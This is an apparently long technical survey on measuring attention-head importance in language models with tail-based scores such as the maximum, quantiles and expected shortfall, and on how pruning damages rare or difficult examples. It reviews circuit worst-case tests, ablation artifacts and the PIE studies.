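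Later tokens are more likely to repeat earlier text because more text comes before them. Grouping tokens by both position and repetition would show which one matters. If the invented head has a mean effect of 0.30 nats on repeated sequences at both position 100 and position 3,000, its average benefit grows with position only because repetition becomes more common. If the effect on repeated sequences rises, the head is probably also making better use of the longer text.

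### When the relevant condition is unknown

Grouping tokens works well only when the groups match what the head responds to. Suppose head A matters only on tokens that begin drug names. If 70 per cent of tokens begin words, head A's mean effect rises only from 0.002 nats over all tokens to 0.0029 over word beginnings. A separate group for drug names would reveal the effect, but someone would first have to think of creating it.

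The condition used to group tokens can also be the right one but defined too narrowly. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that helped with translation. As the model produced a sentence in one language, the head looked back at an earlier version in another language and attended to the word matching the one that should come next. A test for exact repetition would put most of these tokens in the "not seen before" group, or in the wrong "seen before" group, and would miss much of what the head does.

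An alternative is to find the tokens on which the head acts most unusually and look for what they have in common. Adler and colleagues did this with the outputs of several heads over 600,000 tokens, examining the eight most unusual cases for each head. For L6H8 in GPT-2 small, most of the eight involved set phrases such as "as quickly as I could" and "to say the least". Few people would have included a group for such phrases in advance. The same procedure would work with a head's effect on the loss at each token, and scores based on the worst-affected tokens do not require named groups.

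Patterns found this way need testing on new text. With 144 heads and 20 groups, there are 2,880 comparisons, and about 29 would pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance. A result that looks strong can also depend on how one averages. Adler and colleagues found that L6H2's average outputs for the names of months were unusually far from their predictions (p = 0.00014). When they compared individual occurrences of those names with other tokens, the difference almost disappeared (p = 0.75).

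## Scores based on the maximum, a quantile or the worst cases

A score computed from only the most affected tokens can reveal a head like A even if we don't know what those tokens have in common. Such scores all use the same token-level effects, d_h(t), as the mean, but they differ greatly in how they treat rare effects. The familiar 99 per cent quantile, for example, misses head A completely.

### Six alternatives to the mean

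Sort a head's effects on N tokens from largest to smallest and call them d₍₁₎, d₍₂₎ and so on. The main alternatives are:

- The maximum is the largest effect, d₍₁₎.
- The quantile at level 1 − q is the smallest value x such that no more than a fraction q of tokens have d_h(t) > x.
- Expected shortfall is the average effect over the worst fraction q of tokens, (1/qN) Σ d₍ᵢ₎, with the sum running from i = 1 to qN.
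- The root mean square is √((1/N) Σ d_h(t)²).
- The share above a threshold c is the number of tokens with d_h(t) > c, divided by N.
- The worst group mean is the largest of the group means D_h,g.

The table gives each score for head A, which adds 2 nats on one token in 1,000, and head B, which adds 0.004 nats on every token. For the last row, the text is split into four groups of equal size, and all the tokens where A adds 2 nats are in one group.

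| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Maximum | 2 | 0.004 |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 0.004 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Root mean square | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| Share of tokens above 0.1 nats | 0.1% | 0% |
| Worst group mean | 0.008 | 0.004 |

All the alternatives except the quantile rank A first, but some depend on choices that could easily have been different. With a threshold of 0.003 nats instead of 0.1, the share of tokens above the threshold would be 100 per cent for B and still 0.1 per cent for A. This share also ignores severity, so A would get the same score if removing it added 8 nats to the loss on each of the tokens it affects. The root mean square needs no threshold, but squaring removes the sign, so a head whose removal improves a few predictions by 2 nats scores as high as A.

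The worst group mean depends on how the text is divided into groups. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (Zhang, 2026) compares two parts of a model across four groups of text. Removing the first does damage of 4 in one group and 0 in the others, while removing the second does damage of 1 in every group. Both have a mean of 1, but their worst group means are 4 and 1. With G groups of equal size and no negative effects, the worst group mean can be up to G times the overall mean. A reaches this limit in the table because all the tokens on which it matters are in one group. If those tokens were spread evenly over the four groups, A's worst group mean would be 0.002, and B would rank first again.

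### Matching the quantile to the rarity of the effect

A affects only 0.1 per cent of tokens, so most of the worst 1 per cent are tokens on which it has no effect, and its 99 per cent quantile is zero. A quantile at level 1 − q can detect a sparse effect only if the effect occurs on more than a fraction q of tokens.

| Worst share of tokens, q | Quantile of A | Expected shortfall of A | Both scores for B |
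|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 0.05% | 2 | 2 | 0.004 |

The quantile of A jumps from 0 to 2 nats once q falls below 0.1 per cent. Choosing the right level requires knowing in advance how rare the effect is, and a level that works for A would still miss a head that matters on one token in 10,000.

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, changes gradually instead. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, the average of all the quantiles above the chosen level. For A, the quantiles between 99 and 99.9 per cent are zero and those above 99.9 per cent are 2, so its expected shortfall at the 99 per cent level is 0.2. A scores higher than B whenever expected shortfall is taken over less than half of the tokens.

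Expected shortfall also reflects how large the effects are beyond the cutoff. Suppose one head adds 0.1 nats on 2% of tokens, while another adds 0.1 nats on 1.5% and 5 nats on a further 0.5%. Both have a 99% quantile of 0.1 nats, but their expected shortfalls over the worst 1% of tokens are 0.1 and 2.55 nats.

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) found this advantage in a different field. It used language models to write heuristics (quick rules for finding good solutions to hard problems) and compared each new rule with an existing one. In three case studies, rules chosen by expected shortfall improved the average result on the worst 5 per cent of inputs by 46 to 62 per cent more than rules chosen by the 95 per cent quantile. Part of this advantage is built in, because the comparison used the same quantity that the method optimizes. Expected shortfall is also never smaller than the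 mean, as the paper notes, so a head with a low expected shortfall also has a low mean effect.

Expected shortfall still dilutes very rare effects. If a head adds m nats on a fraction p of tokens smaller than q, its expected shortfall is pm/q. For a head that adds 2 nats on one token in 100,000, this is 0.002 nats over the worst 1 per cent, which is below B's score, and 0.02 nats over the worst 0.1 per cent. Reporting expected shortfall at two or three values of q would show how the ranking changes with q.

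### How many tokens a worst-case score needs

Finding out that A matters somewhere takes far fewer tokens than measuring its effect precisely. A sample of about 3,000 independent tokens has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on which A matters, and one is enough for the maximum or the expected shortfall over the worst 1 per cent to rank A above B. With 1,000 tokens, these scores still rank A first 63 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the mean.

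Measuring A's expected shortfall to within 10 per cent, however, takes as many tokens as measuring its mean. As long as all the tokens on which A matters fit into the worst 1 per cent, the expected shortfall is 100 times the mean, so both have the same relative error and need 99,900 tokens. Estimates from small batches are especially noisy, because a window of 512 tokens has only about five in its worst 1 per cent. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) suggests that this noise is a likely reason why training neural networks to minimize expected shortfall often fails.

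For quantiles, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, derived a formula for the sample size. Let x_u be the true quantile at level u. Take n independent samples, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the value in position ⌈(u + ε)n⌉ as an upper estimate, x̂. (The brackets mean rounding up, and ε is a small safety margin.) The probability that this estimate is high enough is

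Pr(x̂ ≥ x_u) = F(⌈(u + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, u)

F(k; n, u) is the binomial probability of at most k successes in n trials, where a success is a sample that falls below the true quantile and has probability u. The estimate can be too low only if at least ⌈(u + ε)n⌉ samples fall below the true quantile, and the formula gives the probability that fewer do. Since the formula uses only this count, it works for any distribution, including power laws with infinite variance.

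Bounding the 99 per cent quantile with 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.005 requires 1,049 samples, and the upper estimate is the sixth-largest value. Bounding the 99.9 per cent quantile with 99.9 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.0005 requires 31,236 samples, and the upper estimate is the sixteenth-largest value.

For head A, the quantile level matters as much as the sample size. A sample of 1,049 tokens contains about one token on which A matters, so the sixth-largest effect is almost certainly zero. Zero is a correct upper bound on the 99 per cent quantile, but it doesn't reveal A's effect. A sample of 31,236 tokens contains about 31 on which A matters, so the sixteenth-largest effect is almost certainly 2 nats. As with averages, tokens from the same documents provide less information than independent ones.

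### Worst cases in three circuits

In the same study, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used high quantiles and maxima to test three circuits (small sets of connections that perform a task) from earlier research. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model's predictions stay the same on average.

The three tasks were:

- Indirect objects: after "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", GPT-2 small should predict "Tiffany".
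- Greater-than: after "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", GPT-2 small should predict a two-digit number above 94.
- Docstrings: in the documentation of a Python function, a small four-layer model should predict the name of the next parameter to be described.

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and combined them into a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the model on the prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it had on the replacement prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.

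They also repeated the test on a million pairs of prompts that were more closely matched, as in the research that first found the circuits. For indirect objects, for example, the replacement prompt kept the same place and object and changed only the names.

| Task | Replacement prompts | Mean KL | Maximum KL | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Any | 5.15 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
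| Indirect objects | Matched | 0.59 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Docstrings | Any | 3.91 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Docstrings | Matched | 1.38 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

With unrestricted replacements, the tails were only slightly thicker than those of a bell curve for indirect objects and docstrings, and thinner for greater-than. For comparison, the largest of a million independent values from a bell curve would lie about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The averages in these tests were already poor, so they hid little. With matched replacements, the averages looked far better, but the worst cases were much more extreme relative to them. For indirect objects, the maximum was 15 times the mean, up from about three times with unrestricted replacements. How thick the tail looks therefore depends partly on what replaces the missing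 parts.

The million pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. If one cautiously treats them as 1,000 independent samples, the formula gives 93 per cent confidence in an upper bound on the 99 per cent quantile, with a margin of 0.005.

Six of the ten worst pairs on the indirect-object task involved a kiss or a necklace. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the prompts by object, these romantic objects again stood out in the highest quantiles, although prompts with some other objects and places also scored badly. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only when romantic objects appear, but did not identify those parts. The ten pairs also overlap. One prompt, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, appears in four of them, and a single replacement prompt appears in five.

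The data set had only eight objects, each equally likely, so a kiss or a necklace appeared in about a quarter of the prompts. Because these prompts were not rare, a table of means for each object might have shown the same problem. But someone would have had to think of grouping the prompts by object, even though the accepted explanation of the circuit gave the object no role.

For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though that word did not appear in the original prompt. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

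These results are about sets of components, because the test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. A bad case might come from one missing head or from the combined effect of many small changes. Restoring the missing heads one at a time on the worst prompts would show which.

### HydraHead's union of five sub-tests

Some methods for choosing individual heads take the maximum score over several tests, but still average within each test. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace most of the attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with a kind that needs less computation but is worse at finding exact details in long texts. They therefore needed to know which of the model's 448 heads were essential for finding such details.

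They used five sub-tests in which the model had to retrieve one or more items from a long text, with eight pairs of prompts in each. Each pair had an original prompt and an altered one that differed only in the correct answer. For each head, they inserted its output from the altered prompt into a run on the original, and measured how far this moved the model from the original answer toward the altered one. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. They held the outputs of later attention heads fixed so that self-repair could not hide the effect.

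The heads identified varied between sub-tests, overlapping most among those that asked for numbers and less among those that asked for long identification codes. Tan and colleagues therefore took the union, counting a head as critical if it scored at least 0.01 on any sub-test, and called this "the conservative choice". This rule is a worst-group score with a threshold. They classified only 29 heads as critical for long texts, and removing the few highest-ranked ones made retrieval collapse.

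But their formula for ranking heads penalizes heads with rare effects. It multiplies a head's importance by κ, the fraction of sub-tests on which the head reaches the threshold. Suppose one head scores 0.30 on one sub-test and zero on the other four, while another scores 0.08 on all five. Ranking by the maximum puts the specialized head first, at 0.30 to 0.08. If each head's importance is its maximum, multiplying by κ gives 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.08 × 1 = 0.08. These scores equal the plain averages, so the specialized head ranks second, just as it does under averaging.

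*RazorAttention* (2024) reduces the memory that a model needs for long texts by storing the full text for only some heads. These are the 14 per cent with the highest induction scores and the 1 per cent that attend most to earlier copies of the current word, so a head needs to rank high on only one of the two tests. *BOSCH* (2026) describes a version that puts both scores on a common scale and uses the larger one for each head. Each score is still a mean over all the positions in a test, so either method could miss a head that matters on only a few of them.

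### Discounting heads that matter everywhere

Another approach compares a head's effect on important decisions with its effect elsewhere. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice is a single-token prediction. Saha Roy measured how far the model scored the character it wrote above the alternatives, then mean-ablated heads and recorded how much of this margin disappeared.

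Many heads mattered even where the model was not choosing anything. Saha Roy ran the same test at positions in ordinary prose, using a random letter as the target. Of the model's 1,600 heads, 309 had a significant positive effect there and 282 a significant negative one. The ranking therefore uses the difference:

I_c = I − I_NULL

I is the head's mean effect on one kind of decision, and I_NULL is its mean effect at the prose positions. If the decisions were the tokens that depend on head A, head A would score 2 − 0 = 2 nats and head B would score 0.004 − 0.004 = 0.

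Removing the top eight heads in this ranking reduced the model's preference for the first letter of a code by 62 per cent, while removing eight random heads had almost no effect. The ranking also differed between kinds of decision. One head was important for telling a code apart from a similar one that the model had mentioned earlier, but ranked near the bottom for choosing the first letter.

However, a low score does not mean that a head is safe to delete. When Saha Roy removed the 100 lowest-ranked heads for the first letter, the model's preference fell by 157 per cent, reversing it. Removing the 100 highest-ranked heads reduced it by 160 per cent. Some of the low-ranked heads matter nearly everywhere, and subtracting I_NULL hides this. The ranking is useful for explaining a particular decision, but an engineer who pruned by it might delete heads like B that the whole model depends on.

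Saha Roy still averaged each head's effects over records and had to specify the decisions in advance. A head that matters only for a few unusual diagnoses could therefore get a low score for all three kinds of decision in the study.

### Larger samples and chance results

The maximum tends to rise as the sample grows. If a head's effects follow an exponential distribution, the expected maximum over n tokens is about (ln n + 0.58) times the mean, which is 7.5 times the mean for 1,000 tokens and 14.4 times for a million. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, the same increase in tokens would make the typical maximum 100 times larger. Maxima from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Quantiles and expected shortfall settle toward fixed values as the sample grows, if the mean is finite.

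The maximum also depends on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that one prompt gives very little information about whether a circuit and the full model compute the same function, because the two may agree on it by coincidence. Adding more of the model's connections to the circuit could even worsen agreement on that prompt while improving it on others. For the same reason, a bad result on one prompt is only weak evidence against a circuit.

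Expected shortfall is less fragile, but ordinary variation also raises it. Suppose that removing a head has no effect on average, but changes the loss on individual tokens by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. Its expected shortfall over the worst 1 per cent is 0.13 nats, not far below A's 0.2. If the variation comes from resample ablation, averaging each token's effect over several draws before sorting reduces it. With 25 draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the expected shortfall to 0.027, while A's effect would hardly change.

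Choosing the best of several options by a worst-case score can also favour one that scored well partly by luck. Zhang measured the worst-group result for ten pruned versions of a model. The version that scored best was 4.87 per cent better than the reference on the sample used to choose it, but 2.76 per cent worse on new data.

In a larger experiment, Zhang removed a quarter of the experts from OLMoE. Experts are blocks of neurons, and each layer of OLMoE has 64 of them but uses only eight for each token. Zhang removed the experts in four rounds, choosing among possible removals by either the average KL divergence over four kinds of text or the KL divergence on the worst kind. Compared with the average rule, the worst-kind rule gave a very slightly better result for the worst kind of text on the sample used to make the choices, but a 32.7 per cent worse one on new text.

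The worst-group rule had left a gap of only 0.0067 between two groups. On new text, the divergence rose more for questions about rare facts than for general text, so rare facts became the worst group. The average rule had left a gap of 0.0876, large enough that a similar change would not alter which group was worst. This was one experiment on one model, and it removed experts instead of attention heads, but it shows that choosing each step by the worst group does not always protect the worst group in the end.

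### Damage caused by the replacement

Some of the worst cases may be caused more by the replacement value than by the loss of the head. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes deletion, which removes information the head would have supplied, from spoofing, in which the replacement supplies misleading information. Spoofing can, for example, make the model treat the prompt like a different one. The docstring circuit's predictions of "file" look like spoofing, since the word came from the replacement prompt.

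To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(a, x)]

L(a, x) measures how far the model's predictions on input x move when a replaces the head's output, and E is the average over inputs. There is no formula for a*, so the search for it starts from the head's mean output and uses gradient descent.

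No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so they do at least as much damage as the best one. Resample ablation uses a random value, so its average damage is an average over the damage done by each possible value, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best constant. All of these replacements remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

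They measured this for the attention heads and neuron layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resample ablation and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. Most of the damage under those three usual methods therefore came from the replacement value.

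Spoofing can be especially misleading in the tail. Suppose a head writes the same neutral output on 999 tokens in 1,000 and an informative one on the other. Resample ablation replaces the informative output with the neutral one on about one token in 1,000, which is real deletion. On about one more token in 1,000, it replaces the neutral output with an informative one from another text, which is spoofing. If both replacements do equal damage, half of the worst-affected tokens are ones on which the head normally does nothing. Mean ablation largely avoids this problem because the mean is very close to the neutral output.

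Optimal ablation minimizes average damage, so it does not guarantee the smallest possible maximum or expected shortfall. One could instead choose the constant that minimizes expected shortfall. By the same argument, no random replacement could then achieve a lower expected shortfall, because the mean damage in the worst 1 per cent of the pooled results is at least as large as the average of the same mean computed separately for each replacement value.

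### Checking the worst cases

Testing on new text guards against chance results. One can rank heads by expected shortfall on half of the documents and recompute the scores on the other half. If a head's worst cases in the first half follow a pattern, such as occurring on drug names, one can compare its mean effect on drug names with its mean effect on other tokens in the second half.

Using several kinds of ablation helps to detect artifacts of the replacement. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, repeated their mean ablations with zeros and with the outputs of other, randomly chosen heads. For a tail score, one can check whether the same tokens are among the worst 1 per cent each time. By chance, two methods would share only 1 per cent of their worst tokens. Some tokens could be sensitive to any change, so the overlap should also be larger than it is between different heads.

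Agreement between ablation methods does not guarantee that a score will identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the usual faithfulness scores, which measure how closely a circuit matches the full model, could rank the worse one higher. This happened under zero, mean and resample ablation. In some cases, a circuit scored higher than one already known to be correct but reproduced much less of the model's behavior on new prompts.

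One can also run the test in reverse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) isolated a small circuit by mean ablation, then removed the parts that were supposed to matter and confirmed that performance collapsed. For a single head, the equivalent is to remove the head, restore its original output only at the positions where it seems to matter, and check whether the worst predictions recover.

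Reading the worst examples is the simplest check, but it doesn't always explain them. In the docstring task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not find a pattern that held statistically across all the prompts.

Even a careful search of a sample can miss the true worst case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for circuits that provably stay within a fixed distance of the full model's output for every input in a continuous region around chosen examples. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated guaranteed upper limits on the error of simplified, more interpretable replacements for parts of GPT-2, and searched for inputs that made the error large. Both the limits and the errors found in the search grew in later layers. These methods give stronger guarantees than sampling, but their worst inputs may not resemble text anyone would write.

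### Pruning methods that come closest

Pruning methods that score single heads by a maximum or a quantile over examples seem to be rare or absent from the published literature. The closest is by Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, who take a maximum within each example and then average over examples:

I_h = E[max Attr_h(x)]

Attr_h(x) contains a value for every pair of tokens in example x. Each value is the head's attention from one token to the other, multiplied by the average slope of the correct answer's probability as the attention weights increase from zero to their normal values. The maximum is the value for the most influential pair.

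Hao and colleagues tested this score on BERT with 200 examples per task. It generally performed about as well as Michel and colleagues' gradient score. But when only 10 per cent of the heads remained, BERT's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was about 60 per cent with this score and about 40 per cent with the gradient score. The two scores also calculate influence differently, so the higher accuracy may not be due to taking the maximum.

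Averaging over examples also hides heads that matter on only a few of them. If a head matters on one example in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such example.

Other pruning methods give extra weight to large values without focusing on the tail. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) measures the size of each head's output on 1,024 text samples and tries combining the values by mean, variance or the square root of the summed squares. The last ranks heads in the same order as the root mean square. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) scores heads by how much their activity fluctuates, while *Efficient LLMs with AMP* (2025) uses mean activity. All three papers measure activity inside the model. A head can be very active without affecting the predictions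 much, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean a large d_h(t).

*DRPruning* (2024) applies a worst-group approach to a whole model. While retraining a pruned model, it repeatedly shifts the training data toward the kinds of text on which the model currently does worst. This may repair some of the damage, but it does not score individual heads.

Tail scores may be uncommon in pruning partly because of the computation involved. The gradient score takes little computation because it never separates the tokens within an example, and getting a slope for each token takes many more passes. A quantile or expected shortfall over examples would add almost no computation, though, because the gradient method already calculates a value for each example before averaging.

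## What happens to the affected examples when models are pruned

Pruning methods that score a model's parts on a calibration set and permanently delete the lowest-scoring ones tend to start with the parts that matter least often in that set. A small calibration set can easily contain none of the tokens on which head A matters, in which case A scores zero and is one of the first parts deleted.

Methods that delete individual weights have the same problem. Wanda, one of the methods that Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, tested, scores each weight as follows:

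score = |weight| × √(Σ x(t)²)

Here x(t) is the activation that the weight multiplies on calibration token t. Suppose two weights are equally large. One multiplies an activation of 10 on drug names, which make up one token in 1,000, and zero on everything else. The other multiplies an activation of 0.5 on every token. Over 100,000 tokens, the square roots of the summed x(t)² are 100 and 158, so the weight for drug names has the lower score. If one token in 250 were a drug name, the square root for that weight would be 200, and it would have the higher score.

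### Examples on which pruned and unpruned models disagree

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, developed a way to find the examples that pruning affects. They trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and 30 more at each of several pruning levels. They called a test image a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE, if the most common prediction in the unpruned group differed from the most common one in a pruned group. Identifying PIEs doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

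On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7 to 72.6 per cent, but it changed the models' most common prediction on 10.3 per cent of the test images. These images were already difficult for the unpruned models, which classified only about 40 per cent of them correctly.

Some of the affected images, called pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs), had no clear correct label. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images. The participants found several objects in 59 per cent of the PIEs, compared with 40 per cent of the other images, and judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the PIEs, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

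Chance may also account for some of the disagreement. Storing the weights at 16-bit precision left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65 per cent, yet produced 2,019 PIEs, more than the 1,819 produced by removing 30 per cent of the weights. Comparing two separate groups of 30 unpruned models would show how many predictions change without any compression.

### The same test on text

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied this test to language. They used BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence and has no attention heads. The models performed four tasks:

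- IMDB: judge whether a film review is positive or negative.
- SNLI: judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- Reuters: assign news stories to one or more of 23 topics.
- AAPD: assign computer science abstracts to one or more of 54 subjects.

The eight pruning methods combined different scores and schedules. Some scored a weight by its size, some by its size and its gradient on 100 training examples, and some at random. They deleted the lowest-scoring weights either before training on the task or in three rounds, with more training after each. Some of the three-round methods also reset the remaining weights to their initial values before retraining. The researchers removed 20, 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent of the weights eligible for pruning, and trained 30 models for each combination. Including the unpruned models, this came to 9,840 training runs.

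The table shows BERT's results on SNLI with the gradient-based score and three rounds of pruning, without resetting the weights.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on all examples | Share of examples that are PIEs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | – |
| 20% | 89.2% | 3% |
| 50% | 87.6% | 5% |
| 70% | 85.7% | 8% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 13% |
| 99% | 65.4% | 28% |

On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell much further on the PIEs than on the whole test set, even when Tropeano and colleagues removed only 20 to 50 per cent of the weights. Other combinations of model and task showed broadly similar trends.

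Part of this difference follows from how they selected the PIEs. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 texts and the most common prediction changes on 50 of them. The unpruned group is right on 30 of the 50, and the pruned group on 15. Accuracy on the PIEs falls from 60 to 30 per cent, while overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The whole fall has to come from these 50 texts, because the two groups agree on the other 950:

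change in overall accuracy = share of PIEs × change in accuracy on PIEs

This equation is exact for the most common predictions and approximate for the average accuracy of the 30 models. A much larger drop in accuracy on the PIEs is therefore weak evidence that pruning singles out certain examples. The number of PIEs and what they have in common are more informative.

The number of PIEs can reflect changes that accuracy doesn't. With the method in the table, removing 20 per cent of the BiLSTM's weights raised its accuracy on film reviews from 87.9 to 88.3 per cent. But the most common prediction changed on 5 per cent of the reviews, so the corrections and new errors must have largely canceled out. PIE rates are harder to compare across tasks. An AAPD abstract counts as a PIE if there is disagreement about any one of 54 subjects, which helps explain why 29 per cent of abstracts were PIEs after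 the same method removed 20 per cent of BERT's weights.

PIEs appeared in common and rare classes roughly in proportion to class size, though the most common class had fewer than its share. Tropeano and colleagues therefore concluded that the effect does not depend on class frequency. The classes were news topics or subjects, so we can infer little from this result about rare words.

The PIEs had slightly harder text. For BERT on SNLI, they scored up to 3 per cent higher on measures of reading difficulty, averaged over the pruning methods, and had up to 6 per cent more difficult words. These differences are too small to predict which texts pruning will affect.

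Training examples differed much more. Tropeano and colleagues ranked them by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer during training, a common measure of an example's influence on learning. In some BERT configurations, 80 to 100 per cent of the highest-ranked examples were PIEs. They concluded that pruning harms predictions on the examples that matter most for performance on new text. But ambiguous or mislabeled examples can also rank highly, so the result is clearer evidence that pruning changes predictions on difficult examples than that it harms predictions on the most important ones.

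### Why some groups lose more than others

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain uneven damage by how the loss changes around the trained weights. If pruning changes the weights by a total distance s, the extra loss for a group of examples a has this upper limit, apart from terms in s³ and above:

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × s + ½ λ_a × s²

The gradient norm ‖g_a‖ measures how steeply the group's loss changes when the weights move. The maximum curvature λ_a measures how quickly that slope changes, and is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

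Training ideally ends where the average loss is flat, but the loss for each group can still have a slope. If 90 per cent of the examples are in group 1 and 10 per cent in group 2, a flat average requires

0.9 g₁ + 0.1 g₂ = 0

The slope for group 2 is then nine times as steep as for group 1 and has the opposite sign. A small change in the weights that lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per example in group 1 raises it by about 0.09 nats per example in group 2.

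Curvature tends to be greater where the model is uncertain. For a choice between two classes, Tran and colleagues' limit on the curvature includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. The term is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This pattern fits Dutta and colleagues' finding that compression changes answers more often when the top two options are close, and it helps explain why PIEs are often hard examples.

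Tran and colleagues saw this pattern when they pruned the smallest weights from a network that classified photographs of faces by ethnicity. As they removed more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, which had 42 per cent of the photographs, but fell sharply for the smallest, which had 7 per cent. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, so a small group can lose little or even benefit.

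Training the model to have the same loss on every group reduced the accuracy gap between groups. In one test with 90 per cent of the weights removed, doing this after pruning narrowed the gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9 to 47.2 per cent. The method works only for groups that someone has labeled.

### Damage caused by the pruning recipe

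Some uneven damage comes from the pruning method and would not occur with a different one. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, studied small networks that sort internet traffic into normal activity and 33 kinds of attack. Removing 80 per cent of the weights in every layer lowered accuracy from 70.8 to 55.2 per cent. Macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, fell more steeply, from 0.542 to 0.271. Seventeen of the 34 classes suffered substantial damage.

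The first layer had only 192 weights, and pruning left 38 of them. Nearly half of the layer's 64 filters no longer received any input. Biswas then tried two other ways of removing about the same number of weights from the whole network.

| Recipe | Weights left in first layer | Weights left in total | Loss of macro-F1 | Classes damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 80% from every layer | 38 | 5,823 | 0.271 | 17 |
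| Keep the first layer, remove 80% from the others | 192 | 5,977 | 0.013 | 2 |
| Remove the smallest 80% across the whole network | 136 | 5,824 | 0.014 | 0 |

Keeping 154 more weights in the first layer prevented about 95 per cent of the loss in macro-F1. To check the cause, Biswas took another network that had survived heavy pruning and cut its input layer to 38 weights. This network failed in a similar way, with 18 classes damaged.

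Biswas does not think this refutes the work by Hooker and colleagues or Tran and colleagues. Their image networks had thousands of weights in the first layer, and standard pruning software for such networks leaves that layer intact.

Tropeano and colleagues did remove the same share of weights from every layer they pruned, but the same failure is unlikely except perhaps at extreme levels of pruning. They left BERT's token vectors and final classification layer alone, and its other layers are far larger than 192 weights. Testing a single threshold for the whole network could have shown how much of the damage was avoidable, but they did not do this. When they removed half of BERT's prunable weights, the share of SNLI examples that became PIEs ranged from 5 to 26 per cent, depending on the pruning method.

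### Calibrating for rare words or common ones

The calibration text also affects which weights a method deletes. Monaco and colleagues argue that small random samples mostly contain common words and miss much of the vocabulary. Their method, ZipCal, builds a calibration set by repeatedly adding the text with the most new words, usually until the set has 128 texts.

One experiment used the pruning method Wanda to remove 25 per cent of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The original model averaged 64.7 on 11 benchmarks. The pruned model averaged 61.5 with random calibration text and 62.2 with text selected by ZipCal, so ZipCal recovered about a fifth of the loss. Using more random text would probably not have helped, because 128 and 1,024 random texts led to almost the same choice of weights.

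Including more rare words in the calibration text makes it less representative of common ones. Monaco and colleagues used KL divergence to compare word frequencies in the calibration text with those in the full dataset. On HellaSwag, a set of everyday reasoning questions, ZipCal reduced the divergence from 16.40 to 7.87 for the less common 90 per cent of the vocabulary but increased it from 1.02 to 2.73 for the most common 10 per cent. These figures describe only the text, so they do not show whether the pruned model's predictions improved on rare words or worsened on common ones.

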